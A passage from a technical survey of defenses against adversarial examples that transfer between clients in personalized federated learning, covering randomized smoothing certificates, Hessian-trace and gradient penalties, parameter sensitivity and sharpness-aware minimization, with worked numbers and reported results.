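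The distance follows from a worst-case argument. Suppose the network answers "spam" on a share p_A of the noisy copies, and the attacker shifts the input by δ. The shift does most harm if the draws that produced "spam" are exactly those lying furthest back along the direction of δ. In that case the network answers "spam" whenever the noise component along δ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The attacker's shift uses up ‖δ‖ of that margin, which leaves "spam" with a share of

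Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. A shift of exactly that length could bring the vote down to a tie.

With more than two classes, the share of the runner-up, p_B, matters as well:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

If the remaining 10 percent of answers all go to one class, the radius is again 0.32. If they are spread evenly over nine classes, the radius rises to 0.45, because the attacker must make a class win that starts with only about 1 percent of the answers.

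This guarantee is especially useful in a federation because it holds for any attacker, whether the attacker used its own personalized model, the shared global weights or the victim's exact weights. Certified accuracy at radius R is the share of test inputs that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least R. In the attacker-by-victim table, a client's certified accuracy at R is a lower bound on its robust accuracy against every peer whose L2 budget is at most R.

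The defender doesn't know p_A and has to estimate it from samples. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, used 100 noisy copies of each image to identify the top class and another 100,000 to compute a lower limit for its probability, with a 0.1 percent risk that the limit was too high. They assumed the least favorable case, in which the runner-up has all the remaining probability (p_B = 1 − p_A). Certifying 500 test images for one client therefore took about 50 million runs of the network.

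Sampling also caps the certified radius at roughly 3.8σ, because even if all 100,000 copies receive the same answer, the lower limit at that risk is about 0.99993.

### Smoothing in federated and personalized training

Alfarra's team tested how federated training and personalization affect these certificates. They trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for 45 rounds with two passes over the local data in each. Much of their work concerns geometric noise, where the client rotates or shifts each image by a random amount and the certificate covers a range of rotations or shifts. Other tests used pixel noise with σ of 0.12 and 0.5, the kind relevant to the adversarial examples described so far.

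Whether joining a federation helped depended on how much data each client had. In the rotation tests, when the data was divided among four clients, a client could train an accurate and robust model on its own. With ten or twenty clients, each had less data, and federated averaging improved certified robustness by over 20 percent. Fine-tuning the shared model locally made little further difference, since all clients had already trained with random rotations.

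Alfarra and colleagues also tested a more realistic case, in which the federation cared only about accuracy. Ten clients trained a shared model without noise, and each then fine-tuned it on its own data with noise. They report that this fine-tuning substantially improved certified robustness to pixel changes, rotations and shifts. With weak noise, the fine-tuned models were clearly better than models trained from scratch with noise on local data alone. With strong noise, the two were similar when there were ten clients, but the fine-tuned models did better when the data were divided among a hundred.

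This suggests that the hostile provider's rivals could each protect themselves without persuading the federation to change its training. The conclusion applies most directly to personalization by fine-tuning. Under FedRep, clients share the whole body of the network, so the federation would average one client's noise-trained body with everyone else's ordinarily trained ones. That client would probably need to fine-tune the body privately at the end, and its body would then no longer exactly match the shared version.

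A further experiment varied the amount of personalization. Each client minimized

λ · Lᵢ(θᵢ) + (1 − λ) · ‖θᵢ − θ̄‖²

where Lᵢ is its own loss, θᵢ its personal model and θ̄ the average of all the personal models. The penalty resembles Ditto's, but the λ here works the other way around, so a smaller value means a stronger pull towards the average. For rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10, the least personal setting tried, λ = 0.1, gave the best certificates. Almost any mixture did better than plain federated averaging, and robustness declined as the personal models moved away from the average. In additional tests with pixel noise and on MNIST, the best value of λ varied.

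This result is in tension with the reasoning about transfer. Keeping models close together may give each of them a larger certified radius, but it also makes their gradients more alike. That similarity is harmless within the radius but helps a peer whose attack budget exceeds it. Whether closeness improves the defense therefore depends on the attacker's budget, and for pixel changes the budgets in the transfer experiments were much larger than typical certified radii.

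These findings may not carry over to personalized federations, for two reasons. The data were split randomly and evenly, so every client had nearly the same task and personalization had little to adapt to. The experiments also didn't test adversarial examples crafted on one client's model against another's, and a model's certificates can't show how far beyond the certified radius it withstands such examples. Even with this split, certified accuracy varied much more among clients that trained alone than among clients that fine-tuned a shared model, and the paper suggests that the spread could grow with uneven data.

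### Choosing the strength of the noise

For an input with d coordinates, the noise vector typically has an L2 length of about σ√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, so noise with σ = 0.05 has a length of about 2.8. An attack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 has an L2 length of at most 55 × 8/255, or about 1.7, so the noise is longer than the attack. The noise would match the attack's maximum length at σ = 8/255.

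That makes σ ≈ ε a reasonable starting point under an L-infinity budget, but noise of the same length as an attack usually changes the loss much less. The attack can put nearly all its length into the direction that raises the loss, while the noise spreads its length over 3,072 directions and moves the input by only about σ along any one of them. If the loss gradient has norm 2.0, noise with σ = 0.05 typically changes the loss by 0.1. On a linear estimate, an attack of length 1.7 along the gradient would raise it by about 3.5.

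The certified radius takes this difference into account, and it leads to much larger values of σ:

| σ | Typical noise length, 3,072 coordinates | Certified radius at p_A = 0.9 | Largest radius from 100,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 0.12 | 6.7 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 28 | 0.64 | 1.9 |

A defender using σ = 0.5 can certify an image against every attack of length 1.7 only if the model gives the same answer on about 99.98 percent of the noisy copies. Noise this strong hides most of the detail in a small photograph. The L2 budget of 4.5 that Kim and colleagues allowed would require σ of at least 1.2, which is more than the entire range of a pixel scaled from 0 to 1. Certifying CIFAR-10 images against attacks of this size is therefore impractical with this method, and any argument for using noise there has to rely on measured robust accuracy.

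A practical way to choose the noise strength is to train the federation with several values between ε and perhaps eight times ε, and fill in the attacker-by-victim table for each. The value to use is the largest one that keeps the loss of clean accuracy acceptable, both on average and for the worst-hit client.

Clients may need different values of σ. If one hospital's scanner produces images with half the contrast of another's, the same σ adds twice as much noise relative to the signal. Rescaling each client's inputs to a common spread before adding noise would correct for this. But the attacker's budget must then be converted to the new scale, because stretching a low-contrast image also stretches any change the attacker has made.

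Training with noise also affects batch normalization, which FedBN keeps private. Noise increases the spread of signals inside a network, and normalization layers record that spread during training, so the recorded values will be somewhat wrong if the client later predicts on clean inputs. A FedBN client can recompute them on its clean data without affecting other clients.

### Where random noise falls short

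Noise removes information from the inputs, which lowers accuracy only a little when the classes differ in large features, such as the overall shape of an object, but more when they differ in fine texture. Since clients have different data, the same value of σ can barely affect one client's accuracy and greatly reduce another's. If the clients share the body of the model, the noise that other clients add also lowers the more sensitive client's accuracy.

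This trade-off is harder for clients with little data. Randomly varying each example can reduce overfitting, but it also makes the task harder, and a few hundred images may not be enough to learn it. In the rotation tests, the certificates of locally trained models worsened as each client's share of the data shrank, which is consistent with this concern. Starting from a shared model partly reduces the problem.

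Adding noise at prediction time multiplies the computation, so a mail provider that votes over 100 noisy copies needs 100 times as much for each message. Certificates use 100,000 draws, but the provider can compute them offline on a test sample. Even 100 copies per message may be too much for a phone. A client can avoid the extra computation by skipping the vote and using the network directly, but it then loses the guarantee, which applies only to the smoothed model. The randomness also hides little from an attacker, who can average gradients over many draws.

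The most serious weakness of random noise is that it almost never resembles an attack. In 3,072 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 0.018 in size. The invented peer in the earlier example reached a cosine of 0.6 with the victim's gradient, which is about 33 standard deviations from the mean for a random direction. A model can therefore handle nearly every noisy image and still fail along a few directions that a peer's model reveals. Xiong and colleagues write that only adversarial training, which trains on deliberately harmful changes, has so far been effective against such attacks, though it requires a lot of computation. This claim comes from their review of earlier work, not from a test against noise.

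Recent work replaces random noise with noise that a client learns. In *Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization* (2026), each of ten clients trains a generator to change a text's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text in a language model. The generator is trained to raise the loss, while the classifier, a version of the language model BERT, is trained to lower it. The server averages only the classifier, so each generator stays fitted to its client's data, which the experiment divides very unevenly. This form of adversarial training searches for the few harmful directions that Gaussian noise misses, but it requires each client to train a second model.

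*MedFedPure* (2025), a defense for federations of hospitals, adds Gaussian noise to an image in stages to drown out any adversarial change, then uses a trained denoising network to reconstruct a clean image before classifying it. A separate detector looks for adversarial inputs. Each client has three local models and weights their answers according to the input. Because the classifier receives a cleaned image, this design could permit a larger σ than classifying the noisy image directly. However, it depends on the denoiser restoring medically important details, and a small lesion may be as easy to erase as an attack.

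## Penalizing sensitivity to the inputs with a trace term

Training with noise makes a model less sensitive only on average, over many random draws. A client can instead compute its model's sensitivity at each training example and add it to the loss as a penalty:

training loss = L(θ, x, y) + λ · S(θ, x, y)

Here S is the measure of sensitivity and λ the penalty weight.

### Three measures of sensitivity

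A spam filter with only two features is enough to show how the usual measures differ. The filter computes a score z = w · x + b and converts it into a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which makes it a logistic model. Its weights are w = (3, 4), and it gives the spam message x = (1, 2) a probability of 0.8. (This requires b ≈ −9.6.)

The squared norm of the input gradient, ‖∇ₓL‖², measures how steeply the loss changes at x. In the example, the gradient is −(1 − p)w = (−0.6, −0.8), so its squared norm is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.0. To first order, an attack with an L2 budget of ε raises the loss by at most ε‖∇ₓL‖.

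The Jacobian J contains the rates at which the network's outputs, rather than its loss, change with each input coordinate. It has a row for every output and a column for every coordinate. The sum of its squared entries is the squared Frobenius norm, ‖J‖²_F, which equals the trace of JᵀJ. The filter has a single score, so J = (3, 4) and the squared norm is 25. To first order, a change δ moves the vector of outputs by at most ‖J‖_F · ‖δ‖, whichever wrong label the attacker targets.

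The Hessian of the loss, H, contains the second derivatives and so measures how fast the slope changes. For the filter,

H = p(1 − p) · wwᵀ = 0.16 × [9, 12; 12, 16] = [1.44, 1.92; 1.92, 2.56]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The trace is 1.44 + 2.56 = 4.0. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along its principal directions, and the trace is their sum. If none of them is negative, the largest can't exceed the trace, and curvature adds at most ½ε² · tr(H) to the first-order estimate. With ε = 0.1, the estimated rise in the filter's loss is 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.12, and the true maximum is 0.122. If some eigenvalues are negative, the trace gives no such bound.

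When the filter's probabilities are correct, the trace equals the average squared gradient norm. Suppose that 80 percent of such messages are spam, as the filter predicts. The squared gradient norm is 1.0 when the message is spam and 16 when it is legitimate, because the filter is then badly wrong. The average is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 16 = 4.0, the same as the trace.

The two penalties act differently on individual messages. If the filter gives a spam message only a 0.02 probability of being spam, the squared gradient norm is 24 but the trace is 0.49. The gradient penalty therefore acts mostly on messages the filter gets wrong, while the trace penalty acts mostly on messages it is undecided about.

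### A trace in the inputs or in the parameters

Writers on robustness also use "trace of the Hessian" for second derivatives with respect to the model's weights. For the logistic filter, this parameter Hessian is p(1 − p) · xxᵀ, and its trace is 0.16 × (1 + 4) = 0.8, or 0.96 if the bias counts as a weight. The parameter trace grows with the squared length of the input, ‖x‖², whereas the input trace grows with the squared length of the weights, ‖w‖².

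Penalizing one trace can increase the other. If the client doubles the filter's weights and bias, p rises from 0.80 to 0.94. The loss becomes flatter in the parameters, with the parameter trace falling from 0.8 to 0.28, but it curves more sharply in the input, with the input trace rising from 4.0 to 5.5.

The input Hessian is also much smaller than the parameter Hessian. It has 3,072 rows for a CIFAR-10 image, while the parameter Hessian has one row per network weight, often many millions.

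### What "input-scaled" could mean

Fan and Chen call the trace component of their defense "input-scaled trace regularization". Their abstract doesn't give a formula or specify which matrix's trace is penalized, so each version below is a reconstruction, shown with its value for the logistic filter.

| Possible penalty | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Input trace times the squared length of the input | ‖x‖² · tr(H) | 5 × 4.0 = 20 |
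| Each diagonal entry times its own squared coordinate | Σᵢ xᵢ² · Hᵢᵢ | 1.44 + 4 × 2.56 = 11.68 |
| Parameter trace, which contains the input's length already | p(1 − p) · ‖x‖² | 0.8 |

Multiplying by the squared length of the input makes the penalty independent of the input's units. If one hospital's images have half the contrast of another's, and it doubles its model's weights to compensate, the predictions stay the same but the input trace is four times as large. With a common λ, the unscaled penalty would also be four times as large for that hospital, while the scaled penalty is the same for both.

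Whether to scale the trace depends on the attacker. If the attacker can change each pixel by up to a fixed amount, the hospital with low-contrast images is more exposed, and the unscaled trace reflects this. If the attacker can change each image only in proportion to its contrast, the scaled trace is the better measure.

Scaling each coordinate separately measures the response to percentage changes in the input. A black pixel has the value zero, so it contributes nothing to the penalty, even though an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can brighten it as easily as any other pixel.

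The parameter trace seems the least likely of the three, because Fan and Chen's defense also raises the model's sensitivity to its parameters, and a penalty on the parameter trace would generally work against that. An input trace has no such built-in conflict, and it fits the purpose of the input noise, which penalizes the same quantity on average. It is less clear why Fan and Chen would use both the noise and an input trace penalty. One possible reason is that an explicit penalty makes training on noise less random, while the noise also accounts for bends and boundaries that the second derivatives at x miss.

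### Estimating the trace without the matrix

Computing the diagonal of the input Hessian H entry by entry would take 3,072 calculations for every CIFAR-10 image at every training step. Hutchinson's estimator approximates the trace with a few random vectors instead. The client draws a vector v whose coordinates are each +1 or −1 with equal probability and computes vᵀHv, the sum of Hᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ over all pairs of coordinates. As with Gaussian noise, the off-diagonal terms average to zero, and because vᵢ² is always 1, the average of vᵀHv is exactly tr(H).

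With two features there are only four sign vectors, and reversing all the signs doesn't change the result:

- v = (1, 1) gives 1.44 + 2 × 1.92 + 2.56 = 7.84.
- v = (1, −1) gives 1.44 − 2 × 1.92 + 2.56 = 0.16.

The two estimates average 4.0, the true trace, but neither is close to it. If a larger model's curvature also lies along a single direction, and that direction involves many coordinates, the standard deviation of one estimate is about 1.4 times the trace. Averaging over a batch of 128 images with similar traces, with one draw per image, reduces the error to about 12 percent of the trace.

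The client needs only the product Hv, not H itself. It computes the input gradient ∇ₓL with one backward pass, then gets Hv by differentiating ∇ₓL · v with respect to x in a second. This takes two extra backward passes for the first sign vector and one for each additional vector. The ordinary backward pass for the weight gradient also becomes slower and uses more memory because it has to go through these calculations too.

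Finite differences avoid the second derivatives altogether:

vᵀHv ≈ (L(x + hv) + L(x − hv) − 2L(x)) / h²

The slope cancels because the two steps go in opposite directions. For the filter with v = (1, 1) and h = 0.1, the formula gives 7.85 instead of 7.84. The client evaluates the loss at three points and runs one backward pass through all three, which takes about as much computation as training on three times as many examples. The step h can't be arbitrarily small because at h = 0.0001, rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic could be as large as the trace.

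A moderate step may be better than exact second derivatives because it can cross a bend in a unit's activation function and capture the change in slope there.

The same method works for the Jacobian J. Computing J exactly for a network with ten classes takes ten backward passes. Computing the squared norm of Jᵀu, where u is a random sign vector with one entry for each class, takes only one, and the result equals ‖J‖²_F on average.

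For the gradient penalty, Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, used a finite difference along the gradient. Let d be the gradient rescaled to length 1. Then

‖∇ₓL‖² ≈ ((L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h)²

The client computes d in one backward pass and then treats it as a constant, so it needs only a second ordinary backward pass to update the weights. The exact method, double backpropagation, differentiates through the gradient calculation. Finlay and Oberman found their shortcut about 10 percent faster than double backpropagation on networks for handwritten digits and about 50 percent faster on networks for CIFAR-10.

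The shortcut also penalizes some curvature. With h = 0.01, the logistic filter's gradient norm is estimated as 1.02 instead of 1.0, and the extra 0.02 is h/2 times the curvature along d. Finlay and Oberman regard this error as useful because a robust model needs a loss that stays close to its linear approximation.

### How much robustness the penalties have brought

Finlay and Oberman trained networks on CIFAR-10 with penalty weights of 0.1 and 1 and compared them with adversarial training on seven-step PGD examples. Their loss contains half of λ times the squared norm. For L-infinity attacks they penalized the L1 norm of the gradient, the sum of its absolute values. They then attacked 1,000 images with PGD and three other methods, one of which uses no gradients, and kept the smallest successful change for each image. Converted from error rates, the accuracies in percent were:

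| Training | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6 | 29.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6 | 75.1 | 29.6 | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0 | 81.5 | 41.3 | 5.2 |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.8 | 83.2 | 46.1 | 10.8 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 54.0 | 12.1 |

The penalty clearly works, and training with it took less than half as long as adversarial training. But adversarial training at 2/255 was better than either penalized network in all three accuracy columns. Finlay and Oberman report that adversarial training has an advantage of about 5 percentage points. That is true of the network trained at 2/255, but the one trained at 8/255 leads by nearly 13 points on 8/255 attacks, though its clean accuracy is 7 points lower.

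On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes, the gain in accuracy under attack depended heavily on the attack budget. Finlay and Oberman counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five guesses. With λ = 1, accuracy under attack rose from 10 to 47 percent at 2/255, but only from 1 to 4 percent at 8/255. Clean accuracy fell from 93 to 90 percent, and training took 34 hours instead of 20.

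A slope measured at x may be a poor guide to a loss that far away. Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, therefore penalized curvature as well. Let f be the margin, meaning the score of the predicted class minus the score of another class, and let K be the largest curvature of f within a distance R of the input. They prove that under an L2 budget no change shorter than the smaller of R and

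f(x) / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ½RK)

can make the other class win. For the logistic filter, the margin is 1.39, its gradient has norm 5 and K is zero, so the bound is 1.39/5 = 0.28, which is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. If the margin had a curvature of up to 10, the best choice of R would guarantee only 0.23.

The K in this formula is the Hessian's operator norm, which for L2 attacks is its largest absolute eigenvalue. It avoids the cancellation that affects the trace, because curvatures of +4 and −4 give a trace of 0 but an operator norm of 4. However, the client has to search for the direction of greatest curvature, for which Mustafa and colleagues used ten steps of gradient ascent for each example and each wrong class. An earlier method by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoided this search by assuming that the curvature is greatest along the gradient, but Mustafa and colleagues compared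 the two methods on handwritten digits and found that the assumption often led to a considerable underestimate.

They tested the penalty on MNIST digits and on FMNIST, a set of small clothing images. To make the second derivatives meaningful, they replaced the network's activation functions with smooth ones. They attacked with PGD, using 50 steps and ten random starts, once with the usual loss and once with a margin-based loss, and kept the lower accuracy. Adding the Hessian term to a gradient penalty improved robustness on both data sets, although on MNIST the difference appeared only at perturbation budgets above 4.0. On FMNIST, adversarial training was still better at budgets up to 4.0. They call the evaluation preliminary, and two small sets of grayscale images are weak evidence that the results would hold for hospital scans or even CIFAR-10.

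Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, penalized the parameter trace for a different reason. Adversarially trained networks often withstand attacks much better on their training images than on new ones. PAC-Bayesian theory bounds the average test loss of networks whose weights vary randomly around the trained ones. With Gaussian variation of standard deviation σ₀ in the weights, the bound leads to the training objective

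robust training loss + ‖θ‖² / (2βσ₀²) + (σ₀²/2) · tr(H_θ)

where H_θ is the parameter Hessian and β controls the balance between the terms. The trace appears for the same reason as in training with input noise, except that here the noise is in the weights.

Wang and colleagues considered Hutchinson's estimator too noisy for training. They also mention work by Ju and colleagues that used random estimates for all layers to make networks robust to wrong labels, so the noise isn't always prohibitive. Their own solution was to restrict the penalty to the top layer, where the trace has an exact formula:

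tr(H_top) = ‖f‖² · Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

Here f is the vector of features that enters the top layer, and pₖ is the probability of class k. The penalty needs no extra backward pass. It also affects the layers below the top one, because f depends on them. In a test with a three-layer network and 500 artificial data points, this penalty eventually reduced the trace of the whole network almost as much as a penalty on all the layers did.

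Under FedRep, the top layer would be the private head. While a client trains the head with the body frozen, f is fixed, so the penalty can fall only if the probabilities move closer to zero or one. When the client trains the body, it can also lower the penalty by shrinking the features, and it then shares that change with the other clients.

The benefit varied with the data and the network. On ImageNet, adding the penalty to the adversarial training of a large image network raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 44.1 to 48.8 percent, while clean accuracy stayed at about 75 percent. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one network gained 0.9 points and another lost 0.7, with a standard error of 0.5. Memory use didn't change, and training speed fell only from 5.5 to 5.2 images per second on each chip.

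These results are good evidence that the parameter trace can improve adversarial training. They don't show that the trace can replace adversarial training, because every network in the comparison also trained on adversarial examples.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) instead finds a small set of directions that the network amplifies for each input, and penalizes changes in the final prediction along them. This concentrates the penalty on a few directions, whereas a trace term spreads it over every coordinate. However, moving along an amplified direction doesn't necessarily raise the loss, so the method corresponds to adversarial training only to the extent that the amplified directions are also the ones that raise the loss. Clients that share most of a network probably amplify many of the same directions, so this penalty could help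 against attacks from other clients, but that would need to be tested in a federation. Xiong and colleagues did work with federations, but they built their defense on adversarial training.

Finlay and Oberman, Mustafa's team and Wang's team all tested single models rather than federations. Their attackers had the victim's own model, so a peer with only a related model should do no better within the same budget. The accuracies above are therefore conservative estimates for a client that trains in the same way on similar data. They don't show whether the penalties also make clients' gradients more alike.

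### Choosing the penalty weight

The noise calculation gives λ = σ²/2 as a starting point for the weight in the penalty λ · tr(H), so λ is 0.00125 for σ = 0.05 and 0.031 for σ = 0.25. The logistic filter's loss on its spam message is 0.22, and the penalty would add 0.005 at the smaller weight and 0.125 at the larger.

The weight λ of a gradient penalty can be interpreted as the ratio of the attack's length to the gradient norm. Finlay and Oberman derive the term (λ/2)‖∇ₓL‖² from an attacker who may make changes of any length but maximizes the loss minus a term that grows with the square of the length. If the loss is nearly linear, this attacker chooses a change of length λ‖∇ₓL‖. With λ = 0.1 and a gradient norm of 2.0, the penalty therefore trains the model against an attack of length 0.2. This length decreases as the gradient shrinks during training.

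A penalty weight λ chosen for one version of a penalty doesn't have the same effect in another. In Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 tests, λ = 1 reduced clean accuracy by 5 points with the L1 norm and by 16 points with the L2 norm. Their finite-difference version of the L1 penalty divides the squared norm by N, apparently the number of input coordinates, which probably explains why the same λ reduced accuracy less with the L1 norm.

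Penalty weights also don't necessarily carry over between data sets. The best weight for Mustafa and colleagues' combined penalty was 0.02 on MNIST and 0.2 on FMNIST, although the image size and network were the same. Wang and colleagues' top-layer penalty was less sensitive to its weight. On ImageNet it worked best at λ = 0.0005 and only slightly worse anywhere between 0.0001 and 0.001.

To choose their weights, Mustafa and colleagues set a minimum clean accuracy, 99 percent on MNIST and 88 percent on FMNIST. Among the settings that reached it on held-out data, they took the one with the best accuracy under attack. This rule would suit a federation, which could apply the minimum to each client separately and measure the attacks with the attacker-by-victim table. For a first search, it would be enough to try weights that differ by factors of about three.

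If λ is too large, the model underfits. A model that gives every input the same output has zero gradient, Jacobian and curvature with respect to the input, so a heavy penalty pushes the model towards this. The signs are low accuracy on the client's own training data and probabilities that drift towards an even split between the classes. Low accuracy on test data alone could also come from overfitting. In a federation, average accuracy across clients can hide the problem if most clients are fine but one with few or low-contrast images has stopped learning.

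Small derivatives can also appear without any gain in robustness. The logistic filter shows how this happens if the client multiplies all its weights and its bias by the same number:

| Multiplied by | Probability of spam | Gradient norm | Squared Jacobian norm | Hessian trace | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 25 | 4.0 | 0.28 |
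| 10 | 0.999999 | 0.00005 | 2,500 | 0.002 | 0.28 |

All three filters classify every message identically, and a spammer needs the same change to get past each of them. Yet the trace is 4.0 for the original and close to zero for the other two. Finlay and Oberman describe both cases in terms of the temperature of a network's final layer, a number that divides all the scores. Neither rescaling helps because, by their bound, a small gradient protects an input only if the loss also has far to rise before the answer changes and stays close to its linear approximation on the way. Dividing the scores by ten removes the distance the loss has to rise, and multiplying them by ten makes the linear approximation inaccurate.

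Smaller weights raise the ordinary loss on this message from 0.22 to 0.63, but when λ exceeds about 0.1, the reduction in the trace term outweighs that increase. Larger weights lower both the loss and the trace on this message. The training objective discourages them only on messages that the filter misclassifies or nearly misclassifies, and a network that fits its training data perfectly has few of those. Penalizing the Jacobian of the scores prevents the network from lowering the penalty by enlarging its weights, because the larger weights raise the Jacobian's squared norm to 2,500.

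A client should therefore record the Jacobian norm and the smallest input change that fools the model, alongside the quantity it penalizes. If the gradient norm falls by a factor of ten but the smallest change needed to fool the model hardly increases, the penalty has mostly rescaled the scores. In Finlay and Oberman's experiments, an L2 gradient penalty of λ = 1 raised the average L2 change needed to fool a CIFAR-10 network from 0.12 to 0.81, although clean accuracy fell to 80 percent.

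Misleadingly small gradients are especially easy to miss when every client in the federation uses the same penalty. The attacker's own model then has them too, so PGD may fail on it and make every result in the table look safe. A real attacker could fine-tune a copy of its model without the penalty to recover informative gradients, then use that copy as its surrogate.

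## Changing how sensitive the model is to its parameters

Parameter sensitivity is how much a model's output or loss changes when its weights change slightly. A term in the training loss can raise or lower it. Fan and Chen call the third part of their defense "parameter sensitivity maximization", which implies that this part raises sensitivity. Most work that links a model's weights to its robustness recommends lowering sensitivity instead.

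Fan and Chen's abstract doesn't give a formula or specify which weights the term covers. At least four quantities would fit the name. Here are their values for the two-feature spam filter from the discussion of trace penalties, with weights w = (3, 4), message x = (1, 2) and probability p = 0.8, leaving out the bias:

| Possible measure | Formula for the filter | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Squared norm of the loss gradient in the weights | (1 − p)² · ‖x‖² | 0.2 |
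| Squared norm of the score gradient in the weights | ‖x‖² | 5 |
| Trace of the parameter Hessian | p(1 − p) · ‖x‖² | 0.8 |
| Squared size of the mixed derivative M, defined below | Sum of the squared entries of M | 2.6 |

A client would minimize L − κS, where S is whichever sensitivity measure it chooses and κ is the weight of the term. Increasing S can raise L, because the filter can increase its loss gradient on a message only by giving the correct label a lower probability, and the Hessian trace is largest when the filter is completely undecided. In a deep network several of these measures have no upper limit, so the client would have to cap S to keep it from outweighing the ordinary loss.

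### The case for raising it

The likely reason for raising the sensitivity, reconstructed here because the abstract doesn't explain it, is that clients' weights differ. Suppose that the victim's model has the same architecture as the attacker's, but its weights are θ_V = θ_A + Δ. For a small Δ, the two input gradients are related by

g_V ≈ g_A + MΔ

where M = ∂²L/∂x∂θ is the mixed derivative of the loss. It has a row for each input coordinate and a column for each weight, and its entries are the rates at which the input gradient changes with the weights. If M is large, even a small difference in weights gives the victim a noticeably different input gradient. An adversarial example tuned to the attacker's weights should then fit the victim's less well.

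But a different gradient isn't necessarily a safer one. Let a be the component of MΔ along the attacker's gradient, negative if it points the other way, and let b be the length of the part at right angles. The attacker's best step under an L2 budget moves the input by ε along g_A, so the victim's loss rises by about

ε · (‖g_A‖ + a)

The length b doesn't appear in this estimate. The right-angled part turns the victim's gradient and so lowers the cosine between the two clients' gradients, but it also lengthens the gradient by exactly enough to compensate. The table shows this for ‖g_A‖ = 2.0, ε = 0.5 and an MΔ of length 1.5:

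| Direction of MΔ | Victim's gradient norm | Cosine | Rise from the peer's attack | Rise from a white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difference in weights | 2.0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Along the attacker's gradient | 3.5 | 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Against it | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| At right angles | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| At right angles, norm held at 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Changing the gradient's direction therefore protects the victim only if something else keeps the gradient from growing. Input noise and a trace penalty can both limit its growth, which may be why Fan and Chen combine the three methods. MΔ would help more if it pointed against the attacker's gradient, but a larger M doesn't make that direction more likely. If Δ and −Δ are equally likely, the changes in damage average to zero.

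The spam filter shows how little turning a difference in weights can produce. Its mixed derivative gives

MΔ = p(1 − p)(x · Δ)w − (1 − p)Δ

The attacker's gradient is a multiple of w, so the term in w only changes the gradient's length. Let Δ = (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to w. The victim's gradient norm is then 1.39 and the attacker's is 1.0, but the cosine is still 0.98. To first order, the attack does 1.36 times as much damage to the victim as to the attacker's own filter. With the opposite difference in weights, it does 0.72 times as much. Greater sensitivity in such a model mainly makes the damage less predictable.

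Only weights that differ between clients contribute to MΔ. These are the private head's weights under FedRep and the normalization parameters under FedBN. Raising the sensitivity to weights that the clients share exactly would not change the direction of any gradients, but the client would still face the drawbacks of higher sensitivity. Under Ditto, all the personal weights can differ, so a term that covers the whole model makes more sense.

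### The case for lowering it

A minimum of the loss is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. Networks at flat minima tend to do better on new data. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, note that a minimum doesn't have to be flat to generalize well, because rescaling the weights can turn a flat minimum into a sharp one that does just as well on new data.

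Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, searches for flat minima directly. It minimizes the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. For each batch:

1. Compute the weight gradient ∇L(θ) and move the weights uphill by e = ρ · ∇L(θ) / ‖∇L(θ)‖.
2. Compute the gradient again at θ + e.
3. Go back to θ and take an ordinary descent step using the gradient from θ + e.

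SAM's uphill step is a one-step L2 attack on the weights instead of the input. It raises the loss by about ρ‖∇L(θ)‖, so to first order, SAM penalizes the norm of the loss gradient with respect to the weights. If Fan and Chen's term measures the same gradient, it has the opposite sign to SAM's penalty. SAM needs two gradient computations per step instead of one.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, tested whether SAM also protects against adversarial examples. They attacked with AutoAttack under an L2 budget of 32/255, or about 0.125. The success rates in the last column follow from their accuracies, all in percent:

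| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Adam optimizer) | 76.0 | 3.4 | 96 |
| SAM | 78.7 | 25.4 | 68 |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 58.3 | 52.4 | 10 |
| Adversarial, L2 | 64.2 | 57.5 | 10 |

SAM improved both accuracies, which neither form of adversarial training did. The model was still wrong on about three in four attacked inputs, even though the attack budget was only a thirty-sixth of the 4.5 that Kim and colleagues allowed in their federated tests. The attacks also targeted single models, so the results don't show how SAM affects transfer between clients.

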